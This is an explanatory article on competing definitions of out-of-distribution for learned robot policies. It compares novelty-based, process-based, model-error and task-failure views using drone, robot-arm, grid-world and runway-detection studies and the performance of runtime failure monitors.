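# Defining out-of-distribution for robots by task failure

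## Robot policies, shifted conditions and detectors

A robot policy is a function that turns a robot's observations (camera images, distances, joint angles) into actions. Engineers used to write policies by hand, but today a neural network often learns them from examples, such as recordings of a person doing the task or the robot's own practice in simulation. A learned policy tends to do well under conditions close to its training examples and less well elsewhere. Machine-learning researchers call those other conditions "out-of-distribution" (OOD), but roboticists disagree about what the term covers. Some apply it to whatever looks unlike the training data, while others use it only for conditions under which the robot does its task worse. The definition determines when a robot's safety monitor should go off.

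In *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2021) trained a small drone to fly through a field of upright cylinders. Its policy takes a depth image, a 50 by 50 grid of distances to whatever is in front of the drone, and picks one manoeuvre from a prerecorded set. Each complete attempt at the task, called a rollout, gets a cost from 0 to 1 that measures how badly it went. For this drone the cost is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the closest the drone came to any obstacle and D is a safety distance. If D is 500 mm, a drone that always stays at least 500 mm from obstacles has a cost of 0, one that comes as close as 100 mm has a cost of 0.8, and one that hits something has a cost of 1. The drone can measure d with its own depth sensor, so it can calculate its cost after the flight without outside help.

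A robot arm in the same experiments had a binary cost, 0 if it lifted a mug properly and 1 if it did not. With a graded cost, someone still has to decide where failure begins. *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* (2022), which also uses a drone with depth images, counts any collision as a failure.

Farid and colleagues trained their drone's policy on 20,000 simulated obstacle fields, all generated by one random procedure. The "distribution" here is how often that procedure produces each kind of field. The policy's expected cost is its average cost over this distribution.

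This drone chooses a manoeuvre once and flies it to the end. Most robots choose again several times a second, and each action changes what they observe next. Engineers call this cycle a closed loop.

### Kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions a policy was trained on and those it now operates in. The standard classification of shifts comes from ordinary prediction problems, where x is the input and y is the right answer. For the drone, x is the depth image and y is the manoeuvre that would best clear the obstacles.

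In a covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons. A course with many more cylinders and narrower gaps would be a covariate shift for the drone, because such images were rare in training but the best manoeuvre for each of them hasn't changed.

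A concept shift changes the relation between input and answer. Farid and colleagues produced one by using a fan to blow air at up to about 5 m/s across courses laid out as in training. Depth images don't show wind, so they looked normal, but the chosen manoeuvres carried the drone closer to the cylinders and it performed worse on the task. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) notes that worn motors can have a similar effect, because a learned model of how the drone responds to commands gradually becomes inaccurate.

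Label shift is a change in how often each answer is correct, while the inputs for each answer look the same as before. Sinha and colleagues imagine moving a delivery drone with a pedestrian detector to a country with more pedestrians. The people look the same as those in training, but a detector that learned the lower frequency will tend to miss some of them.

This scheme fits robots awkwardly because it assumes that examples are independent of one another, and a robot's observations are not. Sinha and colleagues note that a self-driving car trains on a mixture of many trips but spends any one trip in a single kind of weather, so even an ordinary drive differs from the training mixture. A robot can also cause a shift by changing its own behavior. For example, a delivery drone that learned how other aircraft react when it flies slowly and cautiously will meet reactions that its data never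 contained if it starts to fly aggressively.

### Scores, thresholds and alarms

A detector is any program that monitors the robot and raises an alarm. Most detectors compute a score from the latest observations and compare it with a fixed number, the threshold. If the threshold is 0.7, for example, a score of 0.8 sets off the alarm.

A detector's score can measure novelty or predict failure. The obstacle drone's network gives each available manoeuvre a share of its confidence, and the shares add up to 1. If the largest share is small, the image probably resembles nothing in the training data, so a detector can use this share as its score. Farid and colleagues ran this method, called maximum softmax probability, for comparison with their own. It is meant to measure novelty, which is how much an observation differs from the training data, regardless of the effect on the task. A failure predictor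 instead predicts the outcome of the rollout. The 2022 drone experiments used one, a second neural network that takes the depth images and predicts whether the drone will crash.

A detector can raise a false alarm on a rollout that would have succeeded, or miss a rollout that fails. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so whoever sets it has to decide which mistake is worse. Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EqC*, set the threshold for a simulated robot arm using a tenth of their rollouts, allowing false alarms on about 10% of the successful ones. On the remaining rollouts, the detector gave false alarms on 8.5% of the successes and missed 22.1% of the failures.

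A single high score may be noise. Zhang and colleagues therefore raise an alarm only after the score has stayed above the threshold for several decisions in a row, and the method in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) pools the scores from a sliding window of recent observations. Long rollouts give a detector many chances to raise an alarm. In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) monitored OpenVLA, a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs the movements of a robot arm. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores from undisturbed rollouts. Warnings from their quietest monitor were active for only 2.63% of the steps in those rollouts, but they would have interrupted a human supervisor 3.32 times per rollout on average. Some of these rollouts probably failed,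 so not every warning was false.

### Four cases

A rollout's conditions can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the rollout can succeed or fail, which gives four cases. Mahato and Ren's experiment provides a count for each. They ran OpenVLA 100 times in simulation with normal camera images, and 100 times from the same starting positions with a black rectangle over part of the image. It succeeded 57 times with the normal images and 17 times with the rectangle. The table counts normal images as familiar and assumes two perfect detectors, one that goes off whenever the rectangle is there and one that goes off whenever the rollout is going to fail.

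| Case | Rollouts | Flawless novelty detector | Flawless failure predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and successful | 57 | silent | silent |
| Unfamiliar and successful | 17 | alarm | silent |
| Familiar and failed | 43 | silent | alarm |
| Unfamiliar and failed | 83 | alarm | alarm |

The two detectors agree on 140 rollouts and disagree on 60. Measured against task failure, the novelty detector gives 17 false alarms and misses 43 of the 126 failures, about a third, even though it detects novelty without error. These proportions also depend on how common the disturbance is. If only one rollout in ten had the rectangle, and the success rates with and without it stayed the same, a hundred rollouts would contain about 47 failures, and the novelty detector would catch 8 of them.

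Roboticists call a shift benign when conditions change but the robot performs no worse. Farid and colleagues tested one using courses of four randomly placed obstacles. The drone's expected cost was nearly the same as in training (0.02 lower). Maximum softmax probability nevertheless flagged all the test sets as OOD, and a related novelty method flagged 98.6% of them. Farid and colleagues' own detector, which uses the costs, flagged 0.1%.

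How much a shift hurts performance depends on the policy as well as the shift. Zhang and colleagues report that π0, a policy of the same general type as OpenVLA, succeeded in 94.2% of the original tasks in a simulated benchmark. Its success rate fell to 79.6% under changed lighting, 15.8% with a moved camera and 6.6% when the arm started in a different position. A version of π0 that they had trained by a different method succeeded 61.7% of the time with the same moved camera, so a measurement of the images alone could not have predicted both camera results.

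The table also includes 43 failures under familiar conditions. Sinha and colleagues explain that a finite training set has few examples of rare situations, so a model can fail on a rare input even without a distribution shift. The drone in the wind is harder to classify because its images were familiar but the wind conditions were not.

Novelty can still be a useful warning sign, because unfamiliar conditions can greatly reduce success rates. The fullest recent figures are in *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026), a benchmark that tested 17 robot-arm policies in simulation under 42 kinds of disturbance. Success rates ranged from 63.8% to 98.5% in familiar conditions, from 33.9% to 71.2% when the researchers altered the conditions before the start, and from 35.3% to 81.8% when they altered them midway. These figures are averages, and the effect varied widely by disturbance. With a reworded instruction, 12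 of the 17 policies still succeeded at least 90% of the time.

### Errors inside the closed loop

The four cases give each rollout a single label. In a closed loop, however, conditions can change during the rollout, and the robot's own actions can cause those changes.

*Learning Monocular Reactive UAV Control in Cluttered Natural Environments* (Ross, Melik-Barkhudarov and colleagues, 2012) describes a small quadrotor that learned to fly among trees by imitating a human pilot, using one ordinary camera and about ten steering commands a second. The pilot steered around trees early, so most of the training examples showed straight flight with trees off to the side. The learned policy was slightly worse than the pilot, and after a few imperfect commands the drone would be heading straight for a tree, closer than the pilot had ever been. Avoiding the tree then took a hard turn, but the training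 data had no hard turns, so the next command was likely to be wrong too. According to theory that Ross and colleagues cite, a policy's divergence from the correct commands over T steps can be up to T times larger than its error on the pilot's own flights suggests.

To fix this, they let the policy fly while the pilot supplied the correct command at each moment, then retrained it with these examples added to the original data. After three rounds of this in an indoor arena, the drone avoided all the obstacles without the pilot stepping in. In the forest, it avoided more than 680 trees over 3 km. The same kind of small error can therefore lead to a crash or a mild wobble, depending on whether the policy has learned to recover.

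Roboticists call this growth compounding error, and it is still the standard explanation in recent work such as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026). *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, which is much worse than a factor of T. This can happen even in physical systems where disturbances die away on their own, provided the learned policy is smooth and has no randomness beyond simple added noise. The paper also proves that sufficiently varied demonstrations limit the growth. In its simulations, committing to several actions before observing again also helped.

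Committing to actions in advance also has a drawback, because a robot cannot correct errors while it is not observing. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* gives an idea of how much policies normally rely on such corrections. It froze the camera image for an eighth of the usual number of decisions in otherwise undisturbed tasks. The success rate of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster descendant of OpenVLA, dropped from 97.1% to between 32.5% and 55.0%, depending on when the freeze began. A policy called π0.5 dropped less, from 93.3% to between 71.3% and 92.9%.

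Compounding error also makes the two kinds of failure in the table harder to separate. A rollout may begin in a familiar scene, drift through small errors into views that appear in no training example, and fail there. Some of the 43 failures with normal images may well have happened this way. A novelty detector that checked every frame might have caught those, though perhaps too late to act on the alarm.

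Sinha and colleagues observe that OOD has no generally agreed definition and that authors often don't state the one they use. Some definitions are based on the inputs, others on the learned model's errors, and the system-level definition is based on how well the whole robot does its task. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) bases its definition on the processes that generate the robot's experience, and treats a loss of performance as only an observed effect of a change in one of them. Under any of these definitions, an unfamiliar rollout that fails will usually count as OOD, and a familiar one that succeeds usually will not. The dispute is over whether OOD should include unfamiliar conditions that the robot handles well and familiar-looking conditions in which it fails.

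## Defining shift by the inputs or by what generates them

The simplest definition of OOD uses only the robot's observations. An observation is OOD if it is unlikely under the distribution that produced the training data, or far from the training examples, whether or not the robot then succeeds.

Most of machine learning uses a narrower definition. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain that for a classifier OOD usually means a new category, as when a program that sorts pictures of food receives a selfie. Researchers expect the classifier to cope with new lighting or a new style. The survey makes an exception for models that nobody expects to work outside their training conditions, such as game-playing programs, and for high-risk uses such as medical images. In these cases, any change in the inputs should count as OOD, and the model should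 decline to decide. A robot policy falls in between, because its owner wants it to cope with new lighting but a wrong movement can break something.

### Density and distance

Density methods fit a probability model to the training data and flag observations that have low density under the model. Distance methods flag observations that lie far from the training data. *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), a benchmark of detectors, includes a standard version of each.

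Their density method is kernel density estimation. With n training examples x₁ to xₙ, each made up of d measurements, the estimated density at a new observation x is

p(x) = (1 / (n hᵈ)) · Σ K((x − xᵢ) / h)

Each training example contributes a bump of shape K and width h, and the density p(x) is the average height of the bumps at x. The score is −log p(x), so a rare observation gets a high score.

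Their distance method is the Mahalanobis distance. Leaving out a small correction for numerical stability, the score is

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

where μ is the average of the training data and Σ here is the covariance matrix, which records how much each measurement varies and which ones vary together. Suppose a drone tilts more the faster it flies, with a correlation of 0.9 between tilt and speed. When both are one standard deviation above average, the score is 2 / (1 + 0.9), or about 1.05. When speed is one standard deviation above average and tilt is one below, the score is 2 / (1 − 0.9), which is 20, although neither reading is unusual by itself.

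The Mahalanobis distance works best if the data form a single, roughly elliptical cloud. If the drone is always either hovering or flying fast, it never flies at its average speed, yet that speed gets the lowest score. Kernel density estimation avoids this mistake but becomes slow and unreliable when each input contains many measurements, and the obstacle drone's depth image contains 2,500. For images, engineers often instead measure distances between embeddings, which are the lists of numbers a neural network uses to represent images internally.

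All these scores are appealing because they require so little. Mittag and colleagues fitted their detectors to thirty ordinary flights of a simulated lunar lander, without having to crash it or label any flight as good or bad. Robot owners usually have plenty of training data and few recorded failures, which are expensive and sometimes dangerous to collect. A score is also available from the first observation, before the robot acts.

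### Predicting success rates from novelty

Novelty can also predict performance quite well, and the best evidence comes from a robot arm at Google DeepMind. In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) estimated how much a change in the surroundings would hurt a grasping policy without running the robot in those surroundings. They had an image generator edit camera images from the start of ordinary rollouts, for example to turn the light blue or put a trash can on the table. They then measured how far the policy's embedding of each edited image was from its embeddings of the most similar ordinary images. They set a distance threshold so that the share of ordinary images above it matched the policy's ordinary failure rate, about 35%. If 90 of 100 edited images were above the threshold, they predicted a success rate of 10%.

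The predictions were tested in more than 500 real attempts, with twelve changes and two policies. The predicted success rate was off by 0.10 on average for one policy and 0.19 for the other, which is about the noise to expect when each measured rate comes from 20 or so attempts. The predicted ranking of the changes by harm correlated with the real ranking at 0.8 for one policy and 0.7 for the other. The method correctly predicted that changing the height of the table would matter much more than having a person stand close to it. Changing the height by a few centimetres cut the success rate from about 65% to about 10%, while the person made almost no difference.

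This is impressive for a method that used no failures from the changed conditions. But it predicts a success rate for a whole condition, while a monitor has to judge single rollouts. The threshold guarantees that about 35% of ordinary images score as anomalous, but the experiment doesn't show that those images came from the rollouts that failed. Majumdar and colleagues also point out that the method cannot detect a change that doesn't affect the images, such as heavier objects.

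### Novelty depends on the representation

Majumdar and colleagues measured novelty in the policy's own embeddings. Raw pixels or another network's embeddings would have given different scores, and it isn't obvious which scores would be right.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, proved that this problem remains even when the training distribution is known exactly. Suppose that in training a drone's distance to the nearest cylinder was equally likely to be anything from 1 m to 4 m. If we instead record 1 divided by the distance, which is roughly what a stereo camera measures, far distances bunch together and near ones spread out, so the density at each point is multiplied by the square of the distance. An obstacle at 1 m now has a sixteenth of the density of one at 4 m, and a density detector may flag it, although the drone and its flights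 have not changed. Le Lan and Dinh show that a suitable re-encoding can give every point any density, including the same density everywhere. They conclude that detecting anomalies by density requires a stated assumption about what makes a point anomalous.

In *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025), a simulated robot arm with a colour camera learned from 300 demonstrations to put a red block into a bowl. The table and bowl had one pair of colours for the first hundred demonstrations, a slightly different pair for the next hundred, and a third for the last hundred. A detector went through the demonstrations in order and measured how far each was from its nearest neighbour among those so far. If conditions never change, each new distance is equally likely to rank anywhere among the others. The detector's score behaves like the capital of a gambler who bets against this, so it tends to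 stay small while conditions are stable and grows quickly once new examples keep ranking as unusually distant. An alarm set to go off when the score has grown a hundredfold has at most a 1% chance of ever going off if conditions never change.

On the raw images, the score rose sharply soon after the first change of colour. It also rose sharply on the embeddings of a policy trained in the usual way, so this policy had encoded the table's colour. Majumdar then trained another policy with a penalty that increased with the detector's score on its embeddings. The penalty led the network to discard the colour information while still learning where to put the block, and the detector did not signal a shift on its embeddings at any point in the same 300 demonstrations.

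Whether the conditions shifted after demonstration 100 therefore depends on where one measures. Majumdar calls this an observer-centric view. In the extreme case, a warehouse supervisor records only whether each attempt succeeded. If the robot keeps working reliably through changes in lighting and objects, those records contain no shift.

The choice of representation also affected performance. When Majumdar changed the colours much more strongly than in training, the ordinary policy did far worse, while the penalized one continued to work well. But a detector that raises no alarm doesn't guarantee that the policy will succeed, because the training colours varied only in blue and green. As Majumdar notes, a policy could learn to ignore those two and still fail with a red table.

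### Changes that observations do not show

A better representation cannot help when a change leaves the distribution of observations the same. Wibowo and colleagues imagine a robot that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and on the right with probability 0.3, and whose camera shows it the correct side. Later the probabilities swap and the camera image is mirrored. The robot still observes "left" 70% of the time, so the distribution of observations has not changed. The change can be detected only when the robot moves and the image moves the wrong way.

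One disturbance in *OOD-RL-Bench* delays each reading of the lander's state by up to ten steps. Each delayed reading is normal on its own, so scores based on density or distance cannot detect the delay.

Such cases are a reason to define a shift by the processes that generate the robot's experience. Nasvytis (2024) made an early attempt at this in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, with test scenarios that place anomalies in different parts of the loop between robot and environment. According to the summary in *DEEDEE* (2025), sensory anomalies add noise to the observations without changing the physics, while semantic anomalies change the physics, such as the wind or gravity.

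### Five processes

Wibowo and colleagues distinguish five processes. They describe a single step by the true state of the world s, the observation o, the action a, the next state s′ and the reward r, a number that tells a learning robot how good the step was. The probability of the whole step is a product:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

A separate process generates each factor, and any of them can change:

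- The initial-state distribution covers how things stand when a rollout begins, such as the positions of the drone and the cylinders. It includes fixed features of the scene, so a repainted table belongs here.
- The observation mechanism turns a given state into an observation. Moving the camera changes it, and so does a noisier sensor.
- The policy implementation is the way the trained network runs on the robot. Engineers often round a network's numbers to make it faster, which can alter its actions.
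- The transition dynamics determine what happens after a given action in a given state. The fan that blew across the drone's course changed these.
- The reward mechanism assigns the reward for a given step.

Under this definition, a distribution shift occurs only if at least one of these processes changes. Wibowo and colleagues illustrate this with obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule. The observations keep changing, but there is no shift until the rule changes.

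The quadrotor that learned to fly among trees made small errors that led it into unfamiliar views, while the forest, the camera and the physics stayed the same. A novelty detector would probably have flagged those views. Under the definition, however, Wibowo and colleagues count this gap between the training data and the states a learned policy visits as a consequence of learning, not as a shift.

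They treat a lower success rate, like an unusual image, as a possible effect of a shift. The shift itself is the change in the process.

To show why the source matters, they ran an experiment in a simulated 30-by-30 grid, where an agent has to reach a goal without hitting any of ten obstacles and observes only the cells around it. They trained agents with three standard learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, for 250 episodes each, then changed one process and continued training for another 150. The table gives the average success rates over five runs.

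| Process changed | What changed | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (last 50 episodes before the change) | | 95.8% | 81.3% | 73.3% |
| Initial states | Agent starts on the right side, not at the bottom | 55.3% | 72.4% | 59.3% |
| Observation mechanism | View offset by one cell in each direction | 44.0% | 55.6% | 75.6% |
| Policy implementation | Action scores rounded | 86.7% | 82.0% | 80.7% |
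| Dynamics | Obstacles move one cell per step | 80.4% | 58.5% | 45.8% |
| Reward | Smaller rewards and penalties for the goal and obstacles, larger penalty per move | 74.7% | 62.6% | 67.9% |

With moving obstacles, DQN did best and PPO worst. With the offset view, the order was reversed. Results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences in the table may not mean much. These agents also kept learning after the change, unlike most deployed robots.

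Wibowo and colleagues found similar reversals in published results for policies that had finished learning. On a simulated robot hand, the method PIE-G succeeded 60% of the time under the strongest colour changes and 16% under the strongest camera changes, while another method, SGQN, succeeded 32% and 51% of the time. A claim that a method is robust to distribution shift therefore means little unless it specifies which process changed.

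The grid experiment also shows that looking only for a drop in performance can miss a shift. PPO's success rate rose slightly after the offset, from 73.3% to 75.6%, because it was still learning, but its success rate over the whole run was lower than in runs without any change.

### Whether to worry and what to repair

Knowing the source of a shift is not enough to tell how serious it is. In Wibowo and colleagues' figures for a driving simulator, a method called SVEA scored about 8% better than in training under mild changes of weather and lighting, and about 96% worse on new road layouts. Both changes count as shifts in the initial states, as do the two at Google DeepMind, where the new table height ruined the grasping policy and the person made almost no difference. A change in the reward mechanism is also a shift, but it would not alter the movements of a policy that has finished training.

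The same goes for benchmarks that label a disturbance as an anomaly because of where it enters the system. For five of the nine disturbances in *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag and colleagues edited the recording after the flight. These disturbances had no effect on how the lander flew, but a detector still earns credit for raising an alarm.

These are good reasons not to use the source to decide when a robot should stop. But an engineer can't tell from a drop in performance what to repair. If an arm's success rate falls from 65% to 10%, someone may have changed the table or knocked the camera, the gripper may be slipping, or a software update may have rounded the network's numbers too coarsely. New demonstrations would help with the table but would be a poor fix for the gripper. Majumdar and colleagues could improve their policy because they knew which conditions to target. They collected about an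 hour of demonstrations in each of the three conditions with the worst predicted performance, and retraining raised the success rates there two- to sevenfold. Wibowo and colleagues add that a drop alone does not even establish that a shift has occurred.

In the field, however, nobody tells the robot which process has changed, and Wibowo and colleagues leave open how to work this out from data. The results of *OOD-RL-Bench* offer a partial clue, because different detectors did best on different disturbances. Mittag and colleagues rated each detector by how often it gave a disturbed step a higher score than an undisturbed one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Kernel density estimation did best when the readings jumped to a new range (0.997). A learned dynamics model, which uses its error in predicting the next state as the score, did best when every movement became larger than it should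 be (0.927). An engineer could compare the two detectors' scores to guess the cause.

It would often be a poor guess. Kernel density estimation also did best with a stuck engine (0.919), because the lander soon ended up in unusual states. The best detector reached only 0.697 for delayed readings and 0.636 for a change in the dynamics that applied only while the main engine fired. *DEEDEE* replaces the hundreds of features in Nasvytis's detector with two and suggests that many kinds of anomaly affect a robot's recorded behaviour in related ways, which would make anomalies easier to detect but harder to tell apart.

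It is therefore useful to name the cause and the effect of a shift separately. For the robot-arm policy π0, the cause was the moved camera and the effect was the collapse in its success rate. A monitor that decides whether to stop the arm has to detect the effect, while an engineer needs to find the cause to get the arm working again. Sometimes only one is present. The person beside the table was a change with almost no effect, and when a policy fails on a rare input in familiar conditions, there may be no change to find.

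## Defining the danger by the model's errors

A shift affects the task through the output of the learned model. A moved camera, for example, does no harm until it makes the robot's network give wrong answers. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that a runtime monitor, a detector that can reject a model's output, should reject the inputs on which the model is wrong and accept all others, whether or not they resemble the training data. They call this out-of-model-scope detection.

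Let f(x) be the model's answer to input x, and Ω(x) the correct answer. The scope of the model is the set of inputs it gets right:

D_f = { x : f(x) = Ω(x) }

The ideal monitor stays silent inside this set and raises an alarm everywhere else:

m(x) = 0 if x is in D_f, and 1 otherwise

An ideal OOD detector applies the same rule to a different set, the inputs from the training distribution. That set is the same for every network trained on the same data, while a scope is specific to one network. This fits the results for π0, where a version trained by a different method performed much better with the same moved camera.

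Nobody can build the ideal monitor, because the correct answer is unknown while the system is running. For a yes-or-no question, an ideal monitor would amount to a perfect model, since the system could reverse every answer that set off the alarm. Real monitors learn what normal inputs look like from the training data, often using values inside the network, and reject inputs that look different. They work this way whether their designers want to catch OOD inputs or errors. Guérin and colleagues' proposal is therefore mainly about how to judge a monitor. Researchers have labelled test images and can check which ones the model gets wrong, so they don't need a substitute measure.

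### Where out-of-distribution begins

One of their complaints about OOD is that it has no clear boundary. They took the test images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, and brightened them in steps. A network's accuracy fell from 0.937 on the originals to 0.804, 0.552 and 0.379. The images at the first step clearly differ from the training data, but the network still classifies about four out of five correctly, so it isn't obvious that a monitor should reject them. By the last step, some pictures are so washed out that it is doubtful whether "dog" is still the correct answer.

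Guérin and colleagues consider several ways to decide which inputs count as OOD. For one benchmark, two people labeled which images were OOD, but images that are hard for people are not always hard for a network. Another option is to count an image as OOD if it lies outside the region that the training examples span. But almost every new image lies outside that region, including ordinary test images.

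They find one unambiguous rule, which is to call a set of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.75, the first brightness step would be in-distribution and the other two OOD. This is close to the system-level definition, with accuracy in place of task performance. But the rule applies to a set of images, and a monitor has to classify images one at a time.

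### What a perfect OOD detector misses

The main experiment tested whether a flawless OOD detector would make a model safe. Guérin and colleagues paired each of three ordinary image datasets with nine OOD sets and ran two network architectures on each of the resulting 27 OOD datasets. Three of the nine sets contained objects from new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes that make a network fail. They knew which images were OOD, so they could simulate a detector that made no mistakes.

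This detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most cases. This was true even for new classes, where the network is always wrong because the correct answer is not among its options. The errors it missed there were on ordinary test images. With altered and attacked images, it missed a larger share of the errors and also rejected many correct answers.

For example, suppose a test contains the 10,000 original CIFAR-10 images and a brightened copy of each, and a detector rejects exactly the brightened ones. The detector misses all 630 errors the network makes on the originals.

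| Brightness factor | Accuracy on brightened images | Errors caught | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.804 | 1,960 of 2,590 (76%) | 8,040 |
| 3 | 0.552 | 4,480 of 5,110 (88%) | 5,520 |
| 4 | 0.379 | 6,210 of 6,840 (91%) | 3,790 |

As with OpenVLA's partly covered camera images, the detector would catch a smaller share of the errors if the unusual images were rarer.

These 2022 results are for image classifiers. A more accurate network would leave fewer errors for the detector to miss, but some would remain unless the network made no errors on familiar images.

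### Choosing and training monitors

The best monitor also depends on whether the target is the network's errors or OOD images. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors across all 54 combinations of dataset and network. One of them, Outside-the-Box, records the range of values that each class of training image produces inside the network, and rejects any image whose values fall outside these ranges. It clearly caught the largest share of the network's errors, but it did not stand out at finding OOD images. An engineer who chose a monitor by its OOD results could therefore pick one that catches fewer errors.

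Five of the six monitors in the comparison need a threshold, and Guérin and colleagues set each one to the value that best balanced misses and false alarms. In practice, an engineer has to choose the threshold before knowing the results. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies that choice and uses the same definition of an unsafe input.

The choice of target also affects how a monitor is trained. One of the networks misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should treat these images as normal because they are training data, but a monitor meant to catch errors should not. When Guérin and colleagues removed such images before fitting Outside-the-Box, the average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, while the share of its alarms that were justified stayed at about 68%. The gain is small, but it takes almost no extra work.

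*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and Klein, 2022) compared methods from several research fields on the task of detecting a classifier's failures. A simple score based on the classifier's own confidence did best overall. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) found that a method's success at OOD detection did not reliably predict how well it detected misclassified medical images.

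Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the usual scores are also poor at finding OOD inputs. They trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance, computed on the network's internal values, separated the dogs from the familiar classes barely better than guessing (0.537, where 0.5 is chance). The network had learned to tell cats from vehicles, which doesn't require knowing how cats differ from dogs. Confidence scores have a different problem, because a network can be unsure about an ordinary photograph that contains several objects. A score's success at finding the model's errors is therefore little evidence that it finds OOD inputs, and the reverse is also true.

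### Two newer meanings, from aircraft landing

By 2026 the term was also used in aviation, with changed meanings. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, who include three of the four 2022 authors, trained a network to draw a box around the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They counted a box as wrong if its overlap with the true box was less than 70% of the total area the two boxes covered. By this standard, the network failed on about 20% of 2,212 synthetic test images.

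They then added three monitors. The first checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach conditions engineers had designed the system for. The second, an OOD monitor, compared the image's brightness, colour saturation and amount of detail with the training images. The third, which they call out-of-model-scope, applied a version of the box method to values inside the network. The table gives the results per 100 images, of which about 20 produced errors.

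| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Approach conditions | 4.6 | 15.9 |
| OOD | 4.1 | 15.0 |
| Out-of-model-scope | 4.0 | 6.6 |
| All three | 9.7 | 31.1 |

Together the monitors caught about half of the errors and rejected nearly four in ten correct outputs. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors are not yet good enough for safety-critical use.

In this study, a monitor is "out-of-model-scope" if it reads the network's internal values or its output, rather than only the image. Dario and colleagues separate the two kinds of monitor because an engineer can't tell from an alarm based on internal values whether the image was unusual or the network misread a normal one. In the 2022 sense, all three monitors were attempts at out-of-model-scope detection, since they are judged in the table by the errors they caught.

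In a second test, which used deliberately corrupted images, the monitor that read the network's internal values did badly. With the mildest random noise, the network failed on 31.9% of the images. The internal monitor caught about an eighth of these failures, while the OOD monitor caught them all by rejecting 99.8% of the images. Dario and colleagues suggest that the noise also disturbs the values the internal monitor relies on. Measuring novelty in the image itself can therefore help even when the aim is to catch errors, though here it left the aircraft with almost no usable output.

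Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, use the term in another way. Their network locates the four corners of the runway, from which a landing system can calculate the aircraft's position. They broke down the network's internal representation of an image into 512 recurring patterns. They classed a pattern, such as a runway edge or marking, as relevant to the task if it appeared about equally often in images from four sources. They attributed the other patterns to the style of a particular source. An image is out of scope if its representation lacks the relevant patterns that the network depends on.

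Their monitor checks for 34 of the 512 patterns. Given one image with a runway and one without, it scored the image with the runway higher about 96% of the time. The images without a runway were crops that left out all four corners, so no network could have solved the task. The result shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway, but not that it can detect when the network misplaces the corners of a visible one, which Guérin and colleagues would also count as out of scope. The network did make such errors. Its median error was 1.9 pixels, but its average was 4.4 because it did much worse on a minority of difficult images.

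### Harmless errors and dangerous ones

The 2022 definition is the clearest of these, but it treats all errors as equal. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) note in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* that a car that reads a 30 speed-limit sign as 20 is in much less danger than one that reads a stop sign as a speed limit. A pedestrian detector may miss someone on the pavement without consequence.

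*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes 100 simulated driving scenarios in which the car's perception went wrong, for example by missing a vehicle or reporting an obstacle that wasn't there. Only 24 ended in a collision. Because the scenarios were hand-made, this proportion can't be used to estimate how often perception errors cause crashes in real traffic, but a monitor that stopped the car at every perception error would have stopped it in 76 scenarios that had no collision.

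Correcting an error can even make the robot's behaviour worse. Cong and Luong (2026), in *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, ran an object detector on recorded driving images at low and high resolution and passed the results to a simple braking program. In one image, only the high-resolution version detected a bus outside the car's path, but the system misjudged the bus's position and braked hard. The low-resolution version missed the bus and correctly kept its speed. Changing the resolution made the braking better or worse in only 273 of 3,376 images.

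A monitor can be good at catching a model's errors and still protect the robot poorly. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues simulated a car approaching a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars. Their monitor caught about three quarters of the images with detection errors, but it prevented only half of the accidents, and the car lost 80% of its driving time. Model errors and system failures also do not always coincide in simulations of a taxiing aircraft.

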